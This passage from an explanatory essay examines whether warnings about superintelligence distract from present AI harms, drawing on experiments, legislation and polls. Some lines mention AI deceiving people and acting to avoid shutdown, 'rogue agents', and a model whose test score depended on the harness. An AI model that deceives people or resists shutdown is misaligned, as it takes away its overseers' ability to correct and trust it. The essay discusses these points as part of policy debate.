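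Such a law would stop development at a level below superintelligence, and legislators would have to allow for errors when choosing that level. If they had set it at 90% on a test like ARC-AGI-3 and an official had tested Astra only with the Standard harness, Astra would have passed as safe at 62.7%, although it scored 99.9% with different software. A limit of 60% would have stopped Astra with either harness, but it would also have stopped weaker models that nobody had reason to fear.

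## Do warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

Legislators would need a lot of time and expert help to write a law with workable triggers. Critics of the warnings would rather they spent both on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and faked sexual images. The complaint usually combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

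- Warnings about superintelligence distract the public, so people worry less about present harms.
- The warnings divert lawmakers, who write rules for imagined systems and neglect existing ones.
- The warnings serve AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

In its reply to the pause letter, the research institute DAIR (2023) called it dangerous for people to distract themselves with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. It objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" inflate what the systems can do, and it listed harms that the letter left out, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. DAIR also argued that people who think of an AI system as an agent may forget to hold the company that built it responsible.

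O'Sullivan makes all three claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that debates about a future machine draw attention away from people such as warehouse workers, whose movements software already directs. But he accepts that early theorists of superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed policy.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that stories about superintelligence might distract from present harms because they are vivid and easy to talk about, whether or not they describe the greatest risk.

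The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

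Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives.

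| Rating | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The February result is evidence against the claim, since people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. This fits the argument of the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which also notes that Hoes called existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. Any bias she had was therefore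 probably not in favour of the people issuing the warnings.

The experiments' results may not apply to months of news coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. The headlines also concerned existential threats in general, not superintelligence in particular. Ratings are an imperfect measure of attention, since a person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten and still have time to write to a politician about only one.

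No independent team seems to have published a replication yet. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the result is evidence against a simple version of the claim that warnings about superintelligence distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens inside institutions.

Recent polls are consistent with the finding but can't prove it, because they have no comparison group. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% of respondents to another poll were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about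 autonomous AI agents (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The warnings may be too weak to distract anyone for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the events of 2026, which may have made the risk of extinction feel closer.

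### Have lawmakers neglected present harms?

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from a committee of Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as disinformation and child abuse material. O'Sullivan thinks policymakers have already been distracted. He points to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on large models. He also cites Britain's decision to set up a taskforce on extreme risks.

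However, laws with compute thresholds cover products that people use today, and the testing and incident reporting these laws require can also reveal ordinary faults. O'Sullivan's examples show that governments gave large models special treatment, but not what they would have done instead.

One check is whether politicians who propose rules on superintelligence ignore everything else. The most prominent ones do not:

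- Sanders introduced his data centre moratorium six months before his superintelligence ban.
- Hawley, who co-wrote the bill to test for superintelligence, began a separate effort with Senator Jon Husted in September 2026 on concerns about data security and data centres, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă*.
- New York's legislature passed rules for AI companions as well as for frontier models.

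Campaigners also work on both superintelligence and present harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion apps. These are only a few visible cases, though. A fair test would compare the work on present harms of everyone who sponsored a superintelligence bill with that of similar colleagues who did not.

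It is harder to tell whether work on one problem delayed work on another. The critics' best example is probably the EU, which postponed its rules on AI in hiring and lending while its rules for the most capable models went ahead. But the amendments that postponed the hiring and lending rules also added bans on sexual images, and the order of events doesn't show that one set of rules held up the other. To show that the warnings displaced other work, a researcher would need to count hearings, staff hours and drafts before and after the warnings became prominent, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

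Gridlock could explain much of Washington's neglect of present harms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and audits. They blame the many points at which American institutions can block a decision. If they are right, Congress might have done no more about present harms even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

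Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word because, they say, "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They prefer to separate capability, or what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it control.

In their later essay, on the choice of remedy, they consider a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders and Casar ban would restrict people before any harm has occurred, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking, since Congress would have to pass it. Whether it would burden those not directly responsible depends on the danger. A developer would be directly responsible for losing control of its own system,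 but not for criminals misusing its model.

Instead of such restrictions, they want governments to invest in resilience, i.e. society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. That includes:

- using AI to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids
- paying security experts to report flaws
- screening orders for synthetic biological material

They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer.

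Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas restrictions fall on a few unpopular companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this makes restrictions more tempting to lawmakers, and it could plausibly divert them from resilience. They also fear that restrictions will keep growing, and ask their opponents where they would stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives them some reason to worry, because it would restrict even research.

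But Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay is mostly about people who misuse AI. Better-defended hospitals would help against criminals and perhaps against today's rogue agents, but the campaigners fear a system that could defeat any defence people had prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system could exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to them, and rejects, the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". A review in Jotwell notes that their case against AI laws does not extend to those on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

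### Do the companies benefit?

According to O'Sullivan, a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary measures of success, and its executives can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Companies have another motive, according to The Wire Science, because warning about a hypothetical danger costs them less than fixing the harm their products already cause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as Goudarzi (2023) reported.

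*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that warnings attract investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed led to more warnings. Investment and warnings would then have risen together even if the warnings attracted no money. To show that the warnings had an effect, someone would need evidence that investors paid more because of them than they would have for the products alone.

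The Los Angeles Times notes that company leaders have since called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. A business that wanted only to look powerful would have little reason to ask for this. But calling for rules costs little money, and the leading company may gain if the rules hold back its rivals, as Karpf worried Amodei's plan would. Decisions that cost money are better evidence of a company's motives. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed a training run, so neither can earn money from those models for now.

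If AI companies' warnings are meant to win over the public, they have not worked. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors may react differently. A warning can also be true even if it helps the company that issues it.

The claim about hype applies better to promises of superintelligence than to warnings about it. Meta offered everyone a "personal superintelligence" without defining the term, which makes the product sound powerful but not frightening. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport doubts that superintelligence is coming but thinks that trying to build it causes present harms by leading companies into reckless experiments. On his account, a campaigner who fears superintelligence and one who cares only about today's harms could reasonably want the same companies to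 slow down.

### What do polls on superintelligence ask?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It asked about "Superhuman AI", which it described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This description is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

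Of those surveyed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute publicised the combined total of 64%. That share supports a conditional prohibition like the Statement's, but only the 30% clearly support a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

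Several polls in the autumn of 2026 covered related questions. Bryson Gillette used the word "superintelligent" in another survey, reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). CNN asked about AI becoming smarter than humans, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Politico's poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered AI development in general.

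| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | "Superhuman AI", after a description | 30% never, 34% only once safe and controllable |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | companies building "superintelligent AI", smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| CNN/SSRS, September 2026 | Americans | AI becoming smarter than humans | 88% worried |
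| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | US adults | independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% in favour |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | pausing AI development to reduce risks | 48% pause, 31% continue |
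| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | slowing or stopping AI | slow it down; very few would stop it completely |

Safety standards are more popular than opposition to superintelligence, including in the Future of Life Institute's own sample, where 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. A politician could therefore find broad support for rules on today's AI without taking a position on superintelligence.

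The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development. 47% chose to slow down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Politico reported that 48% supported a pause. Some people who would have picked "slow down" may choose a pause when the main alternative is to carry on.

Even identical wording can get different results from different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Questions about AI's benefits can also draw more favourable answers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology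 would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse.

Both Bryson Gillette surveys gave respondents a definition of "superintelligence", so the results show what people thought of one description, not what they think the word means when nobody explains it.

### What can a campaign's poll show?

A campaign can commission a sound poll. Bryson Gillette weighted its 2025 sample to match the population, and the institute published the descriptions that respondents read, which mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Most respondents considered both important. 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to.

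But the sponsor chooses what to explain and what to ask. In the description, respondents read that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks. Someone who had never thought about the subject might answer differently after reading that. The poll is good evidence of how people react to the institute's account, but weaker evidence of what they believed beforehand or how they would vote.

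The poll's measure of knowledge has a similar weakness. Among people who scored high on knowledge of current AI, 72% did not want superhuman AI developed under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is weak evidence that informed people agree with the campaign, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The quiz partly measured awareness of the dangers, so high scorers were likely to be more worried.

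Campaigners can also stretch a result when they publicise it. Hardin and Fortune (2025) both restated answers about "superhuman AI" as views on "superintelligence", a small change because the definitions are so close. Tegmark went further, claiming that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and he evidently counted everyone else. The rest included about 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and 16% whom the pollster classed as ambiguous, and it is a stretch to count all of them as opponents of a race.

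The institute has encouraged independent researchers to run more such surveys. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results suggest that the institute's sponsorship did not create the public's unease about AI, but neither poll measured support for a ban on superintelligence. A government that wanted to know whether there was "strong public buy-in", the Statement's second condition, would need a poll from someone with no stake in the result.

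### Does the name change people's attitudes?

In the 2025 survey, 17% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop "Expert-level AI", compared with 30% for "Superhuman AI". The names may explain some of this gap, but the survey also described the two systems differently, and people had good reason to be more cautious about the more capable one.

An experiment could separate the two effects by giving two randomly assigned groups the same description of a system, called "artificial intelligence" in one and "Super Intelligence" in the other. Any difference in their answers beyond chance would come from the name. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* considers a related possibility, that describing AI in human terms makes imagined minds seem more vivid, but says researchers still need to establish how much this affects the debate.

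Trump's new name for AI has not caught on in Google searches either. CNN's data analyst Harry Enten found that users in all fifty states searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence" in the month to late November, The Daily Beast reported. Enten thought the new name could even hurt Trump, because so many Americans fear AI that surpasses them. That is a guess, since search counts don't measure how people feel about a term.

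The renaming has also made future polls harder to interpret, unless pollsters tell respondents which meaning of "super intelligence" they intend.
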